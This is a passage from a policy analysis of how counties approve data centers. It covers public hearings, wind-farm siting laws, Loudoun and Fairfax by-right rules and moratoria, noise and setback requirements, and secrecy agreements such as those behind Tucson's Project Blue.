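One explanation for these effects is that hearings attract mostly opponents. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2018), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, studied minutes from planning and zoning board meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston between 2015 and 2017, and matched the speakers to voter records. Of the comments on proposed housing, 63 percent opposed it and about 15 percent supported it. The average age of speakers was 59, compared with 51 for other voters, and speakers had voted about twice as often. Women made up 51 percent of registered voters but 43 percent of speakers. In Arlington, where the researchers also checked property deeds, renters were 39 percent of residents and 22 percent of speakers.

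Voters as a whole seem friendlier to housing. In 2010, only 42 percent of Massachusetts voters supported repealing a law that lets some affordable housing bypass local zoning. This comparison is imperfect because people can support such a law and still dislike a building proposed next door. Yoder's *Does Property Ownership Lead to Participation in Local Politics?* (2020) also used records from California and Texas to document large inequalities in who speaks at council meetings.

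Having more young people attend might not change the balance of support and opposition much. In the Boston data, age and sex helped predict who spoke but not who opposed a project. Online meetings in the same towns also drew participants who were older, whiter and more likely to own homes than voters in general.

Meeting minutes show what people said but not whether it changed a board's vote. Unrepresentative speakers may also have the best information. At a hearing on the hypothetical 300-megawatt campus, the few families along the road would be a poor sample of county opinion, but they would know how sound carries across those fields at night. A board can use the hearing to learn about such harms without treating the number of speakers on each side as a poll.

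### Wind farms and county rules

Wind farms resemble data centers more closely than apartments do, because they are large, are often built in rural areas, and mostly supply electricity to people who live elsewhere. Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America*, searched almost 36,000 news articles for protests, lawsuits, legislation and letters to the editor aimed at stopping particular wind projects between 2000 and 2016. They found opposition to 197 of 1,184 American projects (17 percent) and 41 of 231 Canadian ones (18 percent). In the United States, the share rose from 13 percent in the first half of the period to 19 percent in the second.

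Larger wind projects attracted more opposition. American projects that faced opposition averaged 110 megawatts, compared with 70 for the rest. Protests were often small, with a median of 23 people among those whose size American newspapers reported. Opposition was more common in areas with a larger white population and less common where the community owned a share of the project. Stokes and colleagues take the link with community ownership as a sign that sharing profits reduces opposition, though communities that already like wind power may be more likely to invest in it.

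The study does not compare by-right approval with discretionary review, so it cannot show how many wind farms discretion prevented. Its main data also overrepresent projects close to completion. Of 42 opposed projects on a separate list, 25 were missing from the data, mostly because developers had canceled them or had not begun construction. The share of proposed wind farms that faced opposition is therefore probably higher than 17 percent.

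Fixed rules can stop wind farms too. The most common siting constraint is a setback, a minimum distance from houses, roads or property lines, according to the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), which collected more than 1,800 wind ordinances in 2022. The R Street Institute's *State and Local Permitting Restrictions on Wind Energy Development* notes that some recommendations for limiting turbine noise call for setbacks of more than 700 meters, which the institute classes as highly restrictive. A 700-meter setback around a single house rules out about 380 acres, more than the whole site of the invented campus, while a 200-foot setback rules out about 3 acres. Staff could approve every compliant project without a vote under either setback, but under the longer one there might be no compliant projects. A comparison of rules and discretion therefore has to separate how strict the requirements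 are from how projects are approved.

Counties learn from one another when they write wind ordinances. *Learning by Regulating* (Winikoff, 2022) used an original database of county wind laws and found that counties at first copied their neighbors' requirements, but that the laws later diverged. Winikoff presumes that governments were fitting the laws to local preferences and warns that state control would probably hinder this adaptation unless counties lack the capacity to regulate. *Local power* (Lerner, 2022) examined 1,603 counties in 23 states and found stricter wind rules where neighboring counties had more wind farms. Officials may have learned about real harms from those wind farms, or they may have been influenced by political fights over them. Such fights may also explain some of the divergence that Winikoff found.

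### State siting laws

Michigan has tried to limit local refusals. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 233* (2023), in effect since November 2024, the state's utility commission can approve wind projects of at least 100 megawatts and solar or battery projects of at least 50. The law limits the restrictions local governments can impose, and the commission steps in when they exceed those limits, as Columbia Law School's *Michigan Court of Appeals Decision Largely Upholds Michigan PSC’s Renewable Energy Siting* (2026) explains. The commission still decides on each project, so approval is not by right, but the law changes who has discretion and how much of it remains.

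It is too early to say whether the law has led to more construction. Several projects were still waiting for state approval in May 2026, when the state appeals court ruled on the commission's procedures, Newsday reported. The court upheld most of the procedures but sided with local governments on two points, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Local governments have 30 days to start their own approval process, which the commission had counted from when a developer offered to meet. The judges held that the period starts only after the meeting takes place. State lawyers had warned that a local government could then block a project by refusing to meet. The judges also held that every county, township, city or village touching the project's land counts as affected. Townships appealed other parts of the ruling to the state supreme court. A decision was expected in October, according to *Impact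 Stories* (2026) from Advanced Energy United, an industry group defending the law.

The law made many local pauses on renewable energy moot, and Inside Climate News' *A New Michigan Law Countering Local Opposition to Renewable Energy* reported that townships pushed back. However, Interlochen Public Radio (2026) quoted one opponent who did not want a local project but could live with it if the state approved it.

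The Canadian province of Ontario has a longer record. It promoted wind power and took away local opponents' ability to block projects. Stokes and colleagues write that wind power grew rapidly, but that 37 percent of Ontario's projects faced opposition and the province accounted for 78 percent of all opposed projects in Canada. Ontario's generous support for wind probably contributed to both the growth and the opposition, so the figures can't isolate the effect of removing local control.

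### Can data centers follow the housing model?

De Boer (2026) argues in *State Intervention in Local Zoning* that states should apply the lessons of housing reform to data centers. He says states try to attract the industry with tax incentives but mostly leave siting to local governments whose zoning codes suit far less demanding industrial uses. As a result, developers face unpredictable approvals, pauses and lawsuits, while residents bear the strain on infrastructure and lose trust in local government. He proposes a light state override under which local governments would keep their zoning powers but would have to follow state procedures and use objective requirements.

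*The Role of States in Liberalizing Land Use Regulations* (Lemar 2019) describes a precedent for this kind of law. Many states have stopped local governments from banning family day cares, group homes, manufactured homes and small-scale renewable energy equipment, while still letting them regulate specific harms. Lemar calls these provisions tailoring requirements. A version for data centers might stop the invented county from banning the campus but let it enforce a noise limit at the property line.

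However, her precedent is weaker because her examples are all small. If a state forgets to let towns regulate some harm from a family day care, a few neighbors suffer, but a similar oversight for a 300-megawatt campus could affect a whole county. The housing estimates are also averages over hundreds of fairly similar buildings. Kaplow's economic case for rules depends on that kind of repetition, which a county with a single campus doesn't have. The biggest housing projects also have trouble getting quick approval. Gabriel and Kung found that the 28 projects needing a full environmental impact report, which averaged about 300 homes each, spent 504 more days in approval than comparable projects without one.

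Height and distance requirements do not supply the invented campus with electricity or water. Even for Los Angeles apartments, a new underground power circuit added 69 days to approval and 176 to construction, a total of 245 days, compared with the 197 days associated with by-right approval. Suppose the invented campus needs four years for its grid connection and two for land-use approval and construction, and the developer can pursue both at once. Cutting a year from the land-use decision would not open the campus any sooner, but the developer could learn earlier whether to keep paying for the connection.

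If land-use approval is what holds up the campus, delay is expensive. Suppose the finished campus would be worth $1 billion more than it costs to build, and the developer discounts future money at 10 percent a year. Postponing the whole project by 197 days would then cost about $53 million:

$1 billion × (1 − e^(−0.10 × 197/365)) ≈ $53 million

That is more than a hundred times the $420,000 in extra fees and studies assumed in the earlier break-even example. But a company that can finance such a campus can probably survive the loss, whereas a small homebuilder with a bank loan might give up. The same delay could therefore cost a data center developer far more money yet prevent fewer projects, so the Los Angeles estimates of lost construction should not be applied to data centers.

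The political argument for overriding local control also differs between housing and data centers. A town that blocks apartments harms people who would like to live there but cannot vote there. Many of them live elsewhere in the state, so the legislature represents them as well as the town's residents. A data center's users may live anywhere in the world, and a state legislature represents few of them. According to Smart Growth America, data centers also often run with minimal staff and function more like major energy infrastructure than like warehouses. Brookings researchers, cited by The Regulatory Review, found that data centers create some local jobs but fewer than many supporters claim.

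De Boer's case is stronger on costs that cross county lines. If a campus raises electricity bills across a utility's territory, most of the people who pay live outside the host county and cannot vote for its board. A state can weigh their interests, which is a reason to involve it in the decision, though it might impose tighter limits instead of making approval easier.

Schragger, in *The Perils of Land Use Deregulation* (2021), distrusts state control more generally. He accepts that local zoning can exclude poor people, but argues that state legislatures have similar political problems because suburban voters dominate them. In his view, state deregulation of housing would mostly benefit investors and developers, and states regularly stop cities from adopting their own affordable housing policies. Much of this concerns inequality within metropolitan areas and has little bearing on farmland.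 His doubt about whose interests a state will serve also applies to data centers, since most states already favor them with tax breaks.

Lemar's explanation of why states step in supports that doubt. She argues that states give well-organized groups a place to lobby when they cannot compete with homeowners locally. That may correct an imbalance for people who run day cares at home. But data center companies can already afford to bring lawyers and engineers to a county hearing, and a state override would give them another place to win approval.

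By-right approval may also not last as long for data centers as for homes. The American Planning Association links residents' acceptance of a land use to whether they see its social value and trust its operator. Residents often see little social value in data centers or distrust the companies that run them. Kansas City allowed data centers by right until January 2026, when the city council added new zoning restrictions (Britschgi 2026). A state override would prevent a council from adding such restrictions, but residents would then direct their anger at the legislature, as they did in Michigan.

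Winikoff's exception for counties without the capacity to regulate suggests a narrower role for the state. A rural county with two planners and its first 300-megawatt application may well lack that capacity. The state could lend it engineers, supply a tested noise limit and set a deadline, but leave the decision to the county board.

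## Writing rules that approve a data center without a vote

A county that approves data centers by right has to write down in advance everything it wants to control. Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, has the world's largest concentration of data centers, and for about 25 years its staff could approve many of them without a hearing.

### Loudoun County's experience, 2000 to 2022

In 2000 Loudoun's zoning administrator, the official who interprets the code, decided that data centers counted as office buildings, so developers could build them on office land without a hearing. The board of supervisors, the county's elected governing body, did not write data centers into the ordinance until 2014, when it made them a by-right use in 5 of 41 zoning districts. It added design standards but left out the large setbacks and noise testing that residents had asked for, as Murph recounts.

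Data centers grew from 5 million square feet in 2012 to 26 million in 2021, according to a Loudoun County land study (2022). The county measures the industry in square feet rather than megawatts. The 2026 floor area below comes from w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds* (2026), and the revenue projection comes from Murph.

| Date | Data center floor area | Local tax revenue from data centers |
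|---|---|---|
| Start of 2019 | 14.7 million square feet | $256 million (2018) |
| End of 2019 | 23.5 million | $346 million (2019) |
| 2021 | 26 million | Over $500 million (estimate, fiscal 2022) |
| 2026 | 53 million | Over $1 billion a year; $1.3 billion projected for fiscal 2027 |

The projected revenue is about $25 per square foot a year. At that average, the invented 300-megawatt campus would bring in about $22 million a year even at the low estimate of 900,000 square feet, if its county taxed buildings and servers as Loudoun does. Michael Turner, the board's vice chair, says Loudoun's taxes are about 25 percent lower than elsewhere in the Washington area. Juli Briskman, a supervisor who wants tighter limits, acknowledges that the money has fully funded schools and paid for a $16 million crisis center. But she considers the county "fiscally over reliant" on the industry, according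 to States Newsroom's *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026).

By-right approval was only one of the county's advantages in attracting data centers. Northern Virginia had one of the first internet exchanges, and the county began courting data centers in 2007. The county's land study also credits government tax policy. No comparison separates the effect of quick, predictable approval from the effects of these other advantages.

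The rule started to cause problems around 2015, when the industry ran short of industrial land. Developers bought sites zoned for office parks, which the county had meant to sit among neighborhoods, and by 2022 they were building data centers there. The study found a similar problem along Route 7, where the code allowed data centers by right on land that lacked the electrical infrastructure for them and that the county's plan reserved for other uses. Staff could informally discourage developers, but stopping them would take an amendment to the ordinance.

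### What the requirements have to settle

An ordinance first has to define a data center. Loudoun's comparison of data centers with offices worked while they stood in industrial areas, but an office has few machines running outdoors at night. Neighboring Fairfax County had a similar problem because it treated data centers as telecommunications facilities until it adopted a separate definition in 2021, according to JD Supra. A definition should cover the building that holds the servers, the cooling equipment, and any power plant on the site.

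The ordinance also needs a size above which a project loses by-right approval. Fairfax County's *Adoption of an Amendment to Chapters 112.1 and 112.2 (Zoning)* (2024) sets this limit at 80,000 square feet of floor area per building in three industrial districts. At the ratios used for the invented campus, a building of that size could draw 11 to 27 megawatts. According to S&P Global (2026), Montgomery County, Maryland, instead defines a large data center by power demand, as a facility or group of facilities with a combined demand of at least 25 megawatts.

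The rules also need a map showing where they apply. Prince William County, also in northern Virginia, created a Data Center Opportunity Zone Overlay District in 2016. An overlay adds its own provisions to the ordinary zoning of the land beneath it. According to the county's *Planning Commission Resolution*, such districts are placed near power lines of at least 115 kilovolts, on land planned or zoned for offices or industry. This avoids the Route 7 problem of by-right land without power lines, although a nearby line may have no spare capacity.

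Fairfax requires 200 feet between a data center building and residential land, as does Loudoun County's *Zoning Ordinance* (2024). Both counties measure to the property line, so a house 100 feet inside its lot is at least 300 feet from the building. Fairfax also measures to the edge of any residential district, which protects land where nobody has built yet. If a building is within 400 feet of a residential property line, Loudoun requires its upper part to step back 15 feet, starting above the second story or 40 feet, whichever is lower.

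Distance is a weak substitute for a noise limit. Greg Pirio lives 200 yards from a data center in Sterling, Loudoun County, three times the required 200 feet, and he told Murph that its noise disrupts his family's life. A usable limit has to specify a number, a place and a time. Fairfax County, for example, sets a night limit of 55 dBA at a residential property line. The dBA scale adjusts decibels for human hearing and gives little weight to low-pitched sound, so a county worried about a constant hum may want a separate limit for low frequencies.

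Exemptions can make a noise limit ineffective. Prince William County's nighttime noise limits once exempted commercial heating and air-conditioning equipment, and cooling is a major source of noise at a data center. The board removed that exemption for one year while a working group studied the problem, according to the county's *Prince William Board of County Supervisors Votes to Initiate Amendments*.

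A limit can also miss the combined effect of several buildings. For equal sources at equal distances, the arithmetic is:

Combined level = level of one building + 10 × log₁₀(number of buildings)

If each building produces 50 dBA at a neighbor's property line, three together produce about 54.8 dBA. Four produce about 56 dBA, which is over the 55 dBA limit, even though a separate study of each building would show compliance. The county can prevent this by requiring every study to include noise from what is already built or approved nearby.

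Generators need their own rules, which may involve a trade-off between ozone and noise at night. Loudoun allows operators to test generators next to homes only between 5 p.m. and 7 a.m. from May to September, and between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. the rest of the year. The summer hours probably reflect concern about ozone, which forms when exhaust meets strong sunlight, but they also let operators run diesel engines while the neighbors are asleep. Apart from testing, the ordinance limits generators next to homes to backup and emergency use.

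Finally, the ordinance must state what the developer has to prove and when. Fairfax requires a noise study, which is a forecast, before staff approve the site plan. It requires another after construction, before the data center can open, which gives the county leverage because the owner is eager to start operating. But a new data center may open with many of its server racks empty, so a third study at full load would be sensible.

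### The invented campus under Fairfax's requirements

The hypothetical campus has ten buildings of 150,000 square feet each. The nearest building is 250 feet from a house but only 150 feet from the house's lot line. The generators stand in the open, 250 feet from the same lot line. The table shows whether this plan meets Fairfax's 2024 requirements.

| Fairfax's requirement | The invented plan | Result |
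|---|---|---|
| A zoning district that allows data centers | Farmland | Fails; needs a rezoning vote |
| At most 80,000 square feet per building in districts I-2 to I-4 | 150,000 square feet per building | Fails there; the text sets no such cap for districts I-5 and I-6 |
| Buildings at least 200 feet from residential lot lines | 150 feet | Fails; move one building 50 feet |
| Ground equipment at least 300 feet away, or behind the main building | Generators at 250 feet, in the open | Fails; move them |
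| Equipment fully enclosed, unless this is mechanically infeasible | Open-air cooling units | A county official decides |
| A solid wall or building hiding ground equipment and the substation | Chain-link fence | Fails; build a wall |
| At least one mile from a Metro station entrance | No Metro nearby | Passes |
| Noise study before site plan approval | Forecast of 53 dBA at night | Passes |
| Second noise study before opening | Not yet built | Unknown |
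| A distinct entrance, varied walls, and windows on 30 percent of each façade (false ones count) | Blank walls | Fails; redesign |

The first failure is the serious one, because only the elected board can rezone farmland. If the board moved the land into district I-5, an architect could fix the other failures in a few weeks. The required distances take up little of a site this large. On a square 300-acre site with homes on every side, a 200-foot strip around the edge would use about 63 acres. Even in district I-4, the developer could fit the same floor space into 19 smaller buildings, because the cap applies to each building and not to the whole campus.

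Staff would then have to approve the campus, because Fairfax's data center standards don't limit electricity use, water use or the number of data centers in one area. Fairfax wrote them for a crowded suburban county, where 200 feet is a lot of land and the space beside a Metro station has better uses. In a rural county, the same standards would protect well against ugly walls and somewhat against noise, but not against the effects that depend on the campus's total size.

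Limits on density would not help much either. Prince William's overlay district allows floor space equal to the area of the lot, which would be 13 million square feet on 300 acres. The hypothetical campus needs about a ninth of that. Such a limit restrains office towers on small lots, but an AI campus can use all its available power long before it fills its land.

### Power supply and substations

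The rules that applied to the data center near Pirio's house did not cover its power source. Its owner, Vantage, applied in early 2022 to build about 354,500 square feet, mostly on land already zoned for industry. At a public meeting that October, residents did not learn that eight gas turbines would power the site. According to All Virginia News' *Loudoun supervisors approve Dominion Golden Substation 6-3* (2026), Vantage turned to turbines after learning that Dominion Energy, the local utility, could not supply the site until 2040. Vantage calls the turbines temporary and has added soundproofing.

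Murph describes this data center as built by right, but he also reports a rezoning and a special exception that more than doubled its size to about 803,000 square feet. So by-right approval does not fully explain the surprise. Discretionary review can also miss the turbines if nobody asks about them. Either kind of ordinance should require the developer to name its main source of power and to file a new application if that source changes. Neighbors can also sue the operator for nuisance, as one law firm has done for clients in New York, but a lawsuit comes after the noise has started.

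Substations step high-voltage power down for use on a site. If the ordinance leaves them to a separate vote, a developer can have an approved data center and no way to power it. Lewis reported that Prince William's board unanimously rejected a Dominion substation on the same night in September 2026 that it ended by-right approval. In Loudoun the board votes on substations but not on the transmission lines that connect to them. It approved the Golden substation 6 to 3 on November 5, 2026, after Dominion agreed to supply the Vantage site in about two years so that Vantage could remove its turbines. The promise to relieve one neighborhood became part of the case for a substation that serves a much wider area. Opponents had urged the board to consider the turbines and the substation separately.

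Fairfax took another approach in December 2025, keeping substations by right in industrial areas but requiring a 100-foot setback from homes, a 12-foot solid wall, a planted buffer and a noise study. These rules give developers more certainty and neighbors some protection, but they don't limit how many substations and lines an area receives. Amy Weinhouse, a lawyer for the Piedmont Environmental Council, told Murph that Virginia's state commission also fails to address cumulative effects, because it examines transmission lines one at a time.

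A county could add a cumulative limit to a by-right rule, for example by approving data centers automatically until their total demand in a district reaches 500 megawatts and requiring a vote after that. Companies would hurry to reserve the remaining megawatts, so the county would need to cancel reservations when a developer stops making progress.

By-right allowances also affect projects that go to a vote. According to Loudoun County, the developer of the proposed Belmont Innovation Campus told the county board in 2024 that it would cut its plan to the 1.3 million square feet already allowed by right. The developer still offered a road extension and wider buffers along a creek. But a board cannot credibly threaten to leave such a site empty, so it can bargain only over what the developer wants beyond the by-right amount.

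### Ending by-right approval

On March 18, 2025, Loudoun's board voted 7 to 2 to end by-right approval of data centers. The change covered the three industrial districts where by-right approval remained, according to Loudoun County's *Phase 1*. Every new data center now needs a special exception, with hearings before both the planning commission and the board.

The board let some projects already under review continue under the old rules. According to McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*, the developer must have applied before February 12, 2025, the site must be more than 500 feet from homes, and the developer must pursue the project diligently without substantial changes. An increase of more than 5 percent in floor area counts as a substantial change. Schneider and Stolley (2025), in *Loudoun County, Virginia, Eliminates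 By-Right Data Center Development*, confirm that projects closer to homes got no exemption.

Like other limits on floor area, the 5 percent test does not limit power use. If Loudoun had grandfathered the hypothetical campus at 1.5 million square feet, its owner could add 75,000 square feet and keep the exemption. The owner could also install servers that draw twice as much power in the same buildings and still keep the exemption, because the floor area would not change.

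Grandfathering protects people who spent money relying on the old rule, but it also rewards anyone who files quickly when they expect a change. Loudoun's board had advanced its plan before September 2024, when McGuireWoods expected the planning commission to take it up, so developers had at least five months to file before the cutoff. A company that owned suitable land had good reason to submit a plan even if it was not ready to build, because losing by-right status could reduce the land's price. Land for data centers in Loudoun has sold for more than $3 million an acre, according to Data Center Frontier's *Growing Pains*. Nobody has published a count of the plans filed because of the advance notice.

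Fairfax and Prince William handled the cutoff differently.

| County | Cutoff for new filings | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fairfax, 2024 | 56 days before the vote | Site plan approved within a year of the cutoff and built as approved |
| Loudoun, 2025 | 34 days before the vote | More than 500 feet from homes; diligent pursuit; no substantial changes |
| Prince William, 2026 draft | 90 days after adoption | Extensive commitments or substantial spending on the application |

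Fairfax set the strictest timetable. A developer who filed the day after the September vote got no exemption, and one who had filed in time still lost it if the site plan took more than a year to win approval. The one-year limit is fair only if staff work quickly, because a slow review could make a diligent developer lose the exemption. The county could protect such developers by not counting the time an application waits on staff.

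Prince William's draft, by contrast, allowed a three-month window after adoption. It also protected projects with earlier approvals if their developers had relied on them and spent heavily. The spending tests would screen out some speculative filings, but they require officials to decide how much spending is substantial, which brings case-by-case judgment back into a system of fixed rules. The draft may also explain why Lewis's report on the final vote describes both a smaller opportunity zone and an end to automatic approval countywide, which seem to contradict each other. Under the draft, by-right approval remained inside the zone only for projects that met these tests. The zone is separate from the Prince William Digital Gateway, a disputed rezoning in the same county.

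### Loudoun's exempted projects and its 2026 pause

Loudoun's exemptions became a political problem within 18 months. Twenty-three grandfathered data centers remained unbuilt, and supervisors Briskman and Laura TeKrony wanted them to go through hearings and a board vote like any new project, according to FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*. The proposal would set an expiration date for the exempted plans. On September 1, 2026, the board postponed the vote to October 6 and asked the county attorney for advice because members feared lawsuits.

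FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal* reports that Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, argued that the proposal could damage the county's reputation by creating uncertainty. Her objection has some merit, since a grandfathering promise is worth little if a later board can cancel it. Residents near the sites also had a reasonable complaint, because an exemption without an end date lets a company build years later under rules the county has abandoned. Fairfax avoided this dispute by announcing a one-year deadline at the start.

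Residents and elected officials fought Amazon's plan to build data centers on a former George Washington University campus in Ashburn. The project ended without a ruling when Amazon dropped it in October 2026 (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*).

Meanwhile, on July 22, the board voted 6 to 1 to have staff study a wider pause on all data center applications, including substations, while the county finished rewriting its standards. The rewrite covers noise, building heights, substations and on-site power generation, most of which the old by-right rules handled badly or left out. The county expects to finish it in spring 2027.

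In mid-November the board voted 7 to 1, with one abstention, for a 12-month pause. The pause covers data center and substation applications that need a board vote, known as legislative applications, according to EcoPortal's *Loudoun County en Virginia frena durante un año la aprobación* (2026). The board may make exceptions for applications that concern grid reliability. Cornfield's *Loudoun County, U.S. Data Center Capital, Pauses New Data Center Projects* (2026) also describes a delay in approvals for data centers and substations. EcoPortal refers both to new applications and to the processing of legislative applications in general, so it is unclear whether the pause also stops those already filed.

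On those terms, the pause does not cover site plans that staff can approve, so grandfathered data centers can go ahead unless the board ends their exemptions. Some may still have to wait if they need a new substation. The 2025 amendment made special exceptions mandatory for other new data centers, so a pause on legislative applications now blocks nearly all of them. Under the old rules, many developers could have gone straight to staff for approval.

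Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026) reports that County Attorney Leo Rogers had told the board in July that Virginia law allows such pauses only in narrow circumstances, such as when Virginia Beach delayed building permits during a water crisis. He said the state's supreme court had found them generally impermissible, and he warned that a pause probably could not cover applications approved by staff. The board addressed that last warning by limiting the pause to legislative applications, but it did not resolve whether it could pause applications at all. Loudoun would have to argue either that its circumstances resemble an emergency or that delaying its own votes differs from a moratorium.

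Two companies sued Loudoun County and its board in early December (Key, 2026, *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications*). Their lawsuits challenge the denial of two specific applications, so the courts may decide the cases without ruling on the pause.

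## Confidentiality agreements before the public knows

A developer may work on a site for a year or more before it files anything for staff to check or a board to vote on. In that time it looks for land, power and water, and often asks the people it deals with to keep the project confidential. Residents may first hear of a project after officials have agreed to its main terms.

### The search for a site

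The company that will use a data center often stays out of the first conversations. Site consultants may compare counties for it, and a separate developer may buy the land. In Mason County, Kentucky, a man who would not give his name offered Timothy Grosser $10 million for his 250-acre farm on behalf of a "Fortune 100 company", according to *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025). To learn more, Grosser would have had to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep the project's details secret. He refused, but 18 of the 20 landowners who received offers agreed to sell if the project went ahead. Their contracts work much like land options, in which a developer pays for the right to buy later at a fixed price. Either arrangement gives the developer control of the land before it knows whether it can get permits.

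Developers also use shell companies, which can own land or file papers without revealing who is behind them. In Arkansas, Willowbend Capital LLC applied for permits on Google's behalf, and Google's name stayed out of the public filings (Quartz, 2026). Officials usually refer to the project by a code name. In Rapides Parish, Louisiana, the NDAs for a single campus used two, "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel", and a resident searching meeting agendas for "data center" would have missed both.

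### What officials promise

Most of these agreements define confidential information very broadly. Uphaus's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* reported that Amazon's NDAs with Stafford County, Virginia, cover any nonpublic information that the company marks as confidential or that "reasonably should be considered as confidential". Cautious officials will say nothing because they have to guess what the second category includes.

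Pima County, Arizona, which includes Tucson, signed a nondisclosure agreement with Amazon Web Services in 2023. It covered "the nature, content and existence of the parties' commercial relationship", according to the Arizona Daily Star, so officials could not disclose that they were talking to Amazon. The agreement lasted for five years or until the project was complete, whichever came first. By then, the public decisions about the project would already have been made. The local news site AZ Luminaria (2025) found that the county also agreed not to tell its own personnel who the final user was unless the law required it.

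A county cannot sign away its duties under public records law, and Pima's agreement allowed any release that the law required. But the county had to give Amazon 10 days' notice first, so the company could ask a court to block the release.

How much officials can keep secret under an NDA therefore depends on the state. Kentucky exempts records about a business's possible location until someone has publicly disclosed its interest, and Mason County residents and NBC News failed to get records there. Virginia exempts some proprietary records that a company supplied under a promise of confidentiality, so signing an NDA can help make a record exempt. In Botetourt County, Virginia, a water authority blacked out how much water a Google project would use, according to WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026). Officials can still choose to release exempt records.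 Orange County, Virginia, first withheld two NDAs under the state's exemption, but its board later ordered their full release.

Even an NDA with no legal force can keep an official quiet. Huangpu reports in *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements* that Larry Padora, a county commissioner in Schuylkill County, Pennsylvania, signed one after the county's lawyer told him and the company that it would be unenforceable under the state's transparency laws. Padora still did not reveal that Amazon was the planned user until after the announcement.

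### How common the agreements are

Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and Viktor Newby, a student there, made the most systematic count. They sent records requests to every Virginia locality with a proposed or existing data center, and 25 of 31 localities had at least one NDA with a data center company, according to the university's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* misidentifies the 31 localities as projects, and Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret* misidentifies them as officials.

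The study found that about four in five of these local governments had signed an NDA. This doesn't mean that four in five projects were secret, because a county with one NDA and a dozen data centers counts once. Bonds thinks the count is probably low, because some governments may not treat an NDA as a public record. The count could also be too high, since the research team noted that some of Amazon's agreements might concern distribution warehouses.

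Other counts lack a comparable total. Spotlight PA, where Huangpu reports, used records requests to find at least eight NDAs that Pennsylvania officials had signed for data centers. Type Investigations (2026) reports that at least 50 public officials in Louisiana signed NDAs for projects of all kinds after Governor Jeff Landry took office in 2024. It also reports that no elected official had signed one with the state's development agency in his predecessor's last four years. NBC News reviewed more than 30 data center proposals in 14 states and found that in most of them local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with apparent shell companies. Reporters tend to look at disputed projects, so the share among all proposals may be lower.

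### Project Blue

Project Blue was the code name for a plan to build up to ten data centers on 290 acres of county land southeast of Tucson. Pima County's procurement director signed the 2023 NDA under authority that the elected board of supervisors had delegated to her office. In June 2024 the county signed a second NDA with IPI Management LLC, a Delaware company. Tucson's director of economic initiatives signed for the city.

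Some elected officials did not know what their staff had promised. Matt Heinz, a county supervisor, told NBC News that he learned of the NDA when a developer's spokesperson accused him of breaking it by talking to a newspaper. AZ Luminaria reported that Tucson's mayor met the project's leaders in 2023 without knowing the project was a data center, and that council member Nikki Lee saw a draft agreement in May 2025 but could not discuss it publicly until July.

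On June 17, 2025, Pima County's supervisors voted 3 to 2 to sell the land to a developer, Beale Infrastructure, for $20.8 million. They also rezoned the land. The company had insisted on keeping its electricity and water use secret, according to KGUN 9's *Pima Supes want less secrecy in business deals*. In its announcement, *Supervisors approve billion-dollar development deal with data center provider* (2025), the county promised to name the operator later.

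The name came out in July, when the county administrator released a one-page memo from 2023 that identified Amazon Web Services. County officials later called the disclosure a mistake. That month the city also published its own figures on the City of Tucson's *Project Blue* page, which said the project's first two sites would use about 1,910 acre-feet of reclaimed water a year, or roughly 620 million gallons. The page acknowledged that the NDA had left a "communication void". Beale wanted Tucson to annex the site so that the project could use city water. The council had scheduled a public hearing for August 19, but on August 6 it voted unanimously against annexation.

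That vote did not stop the campus. The land sale depended on annexation, but Beale said the condition was there to protect the buyer, and waived it. In late August Beale and the local utility asked state regulators to approve a supply of 286 megawatts, nearly as much as the invented campus would use. Beale then switched to an air-cooled design that needs far less water. Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025) reports that Amazon withdrew after the switch. The regulators approved the power agreement 4 to 1 in December. In Heinz's view, the county could by then have blocked the sale only with evidence of a crime or fraud.

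A year later, Beale had cleared the land, and the wells had permits for 96 acre-feet of groundwater a year, according to *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (Kunichoff, 2026). The first phase could be finished by the end of 2028. The county had originally said the first building might open in 2027.

Secrecy was only one reason for the council's refusal, since residents also objected to the water and power use. But because of the secrecy, the county committed to a sale before residents had the figures for either, and the city council then faced their anger. The case also suggests that officials should care more about those figures than about the company's name, since the campus still needs its 286 megawatts even though Amazon left.

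### When there is no vote

In September 2025 the supervisors voted 4 to 1 for a stricter NDA policy. New agreements would last 180 days at first, staff would give the board a confidential list of them every quarter, and the county would disclose a project's details at least 90 days before any vote by a county public body. The dissenter, Steve Christy, warned that companies would see the policy as a sign that Pima County was "not open for business", AZ Luminaria reported.

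County staff had signed an NDA in early 2025 for another project, Project Gravel, an eight-building campus that *New 160-acre data center proposed in Sahuarita* (Cree, 2026) places on 160 acres near that town. The new policy did not cover this or other older agreements because county lawyers had reportedly concluded that the county could not amend existing contracts, according to *Another secret data center* (Ferguson, 2026). In September 2026 the supervisors took up a proposal to ask the companies to accept the new limits voluntarily.

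The second gap, which is more serious for a county that uses by-right approval, is that a duty to publish 90 days before a vote has no effect if there is no vote. In *What is Project Gravel?*, Ferguson (2026) found in county records that the project's developer hopes to rely on a 1969 industrial rezoning, which could let staff approve the campus without a board vote. The board may still have to hold a hearing on the campus's substation, but it is unclear whether it could refuse a substation that meets the county code.

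Secrecy can also distort the rules. In Mason County, the unnamed developer hoped to have the zoning laws amended to allow its project. Officials who know about such a plan can draft general requirements that suit one company, while future neighbors who don't know about it see no reason to attend the drafting sessions.

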